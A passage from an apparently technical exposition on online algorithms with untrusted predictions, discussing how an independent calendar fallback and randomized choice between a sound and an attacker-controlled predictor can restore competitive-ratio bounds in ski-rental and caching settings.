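A fallback that uses separate data can restore a bound even if the main data is false. Suppose the company keeps the slow counter but adds an independent calendar, which it uses to block any purchase before day 50 and force one on day 200. Every purchase now falls within the range that the original proof allows. In the 1000-day season, the company buys on day 200 and pays 299 instead of 590, so its ratio is below 3. The consistency bound of 1.5 still does not hold. An attacker would have to falsify the calendar as well to break the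 robustness bound. The calendar is a safeguard only if it doesn't get its time from the same source as the counter.

The calendar works because it takes effect before the company commits. Zhao and colleagues stress that a safety mechanism can act only while its signal is available and the action is still reversible, and that a fallback needs its own proof. In a cache, the fallback may need different pages from the ones in memory, and the proof has to count the misses caused by loading them.

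Separate predictors can also restore some of the independence that an attacker's timing destroys. Suppose a 1000-page cache has two predictors, one sound and one controlled by an attacker, and the operator tosses a fair coin to choose between them for each request. Each suggestion the cache receives is then bad with probability at most 1/2, however the attacker times the false ones. Dallot and colleagues don't propose this, but their theorem then gives a ratio of at most 8 at λ = 1/2, instead of 29.9. The argument assumes that the sound predictor is always right and that the attacker can neither see the coin tosses nor influence the sound predictor. The last assumption is doubtful if both predictors read the same telemetry.
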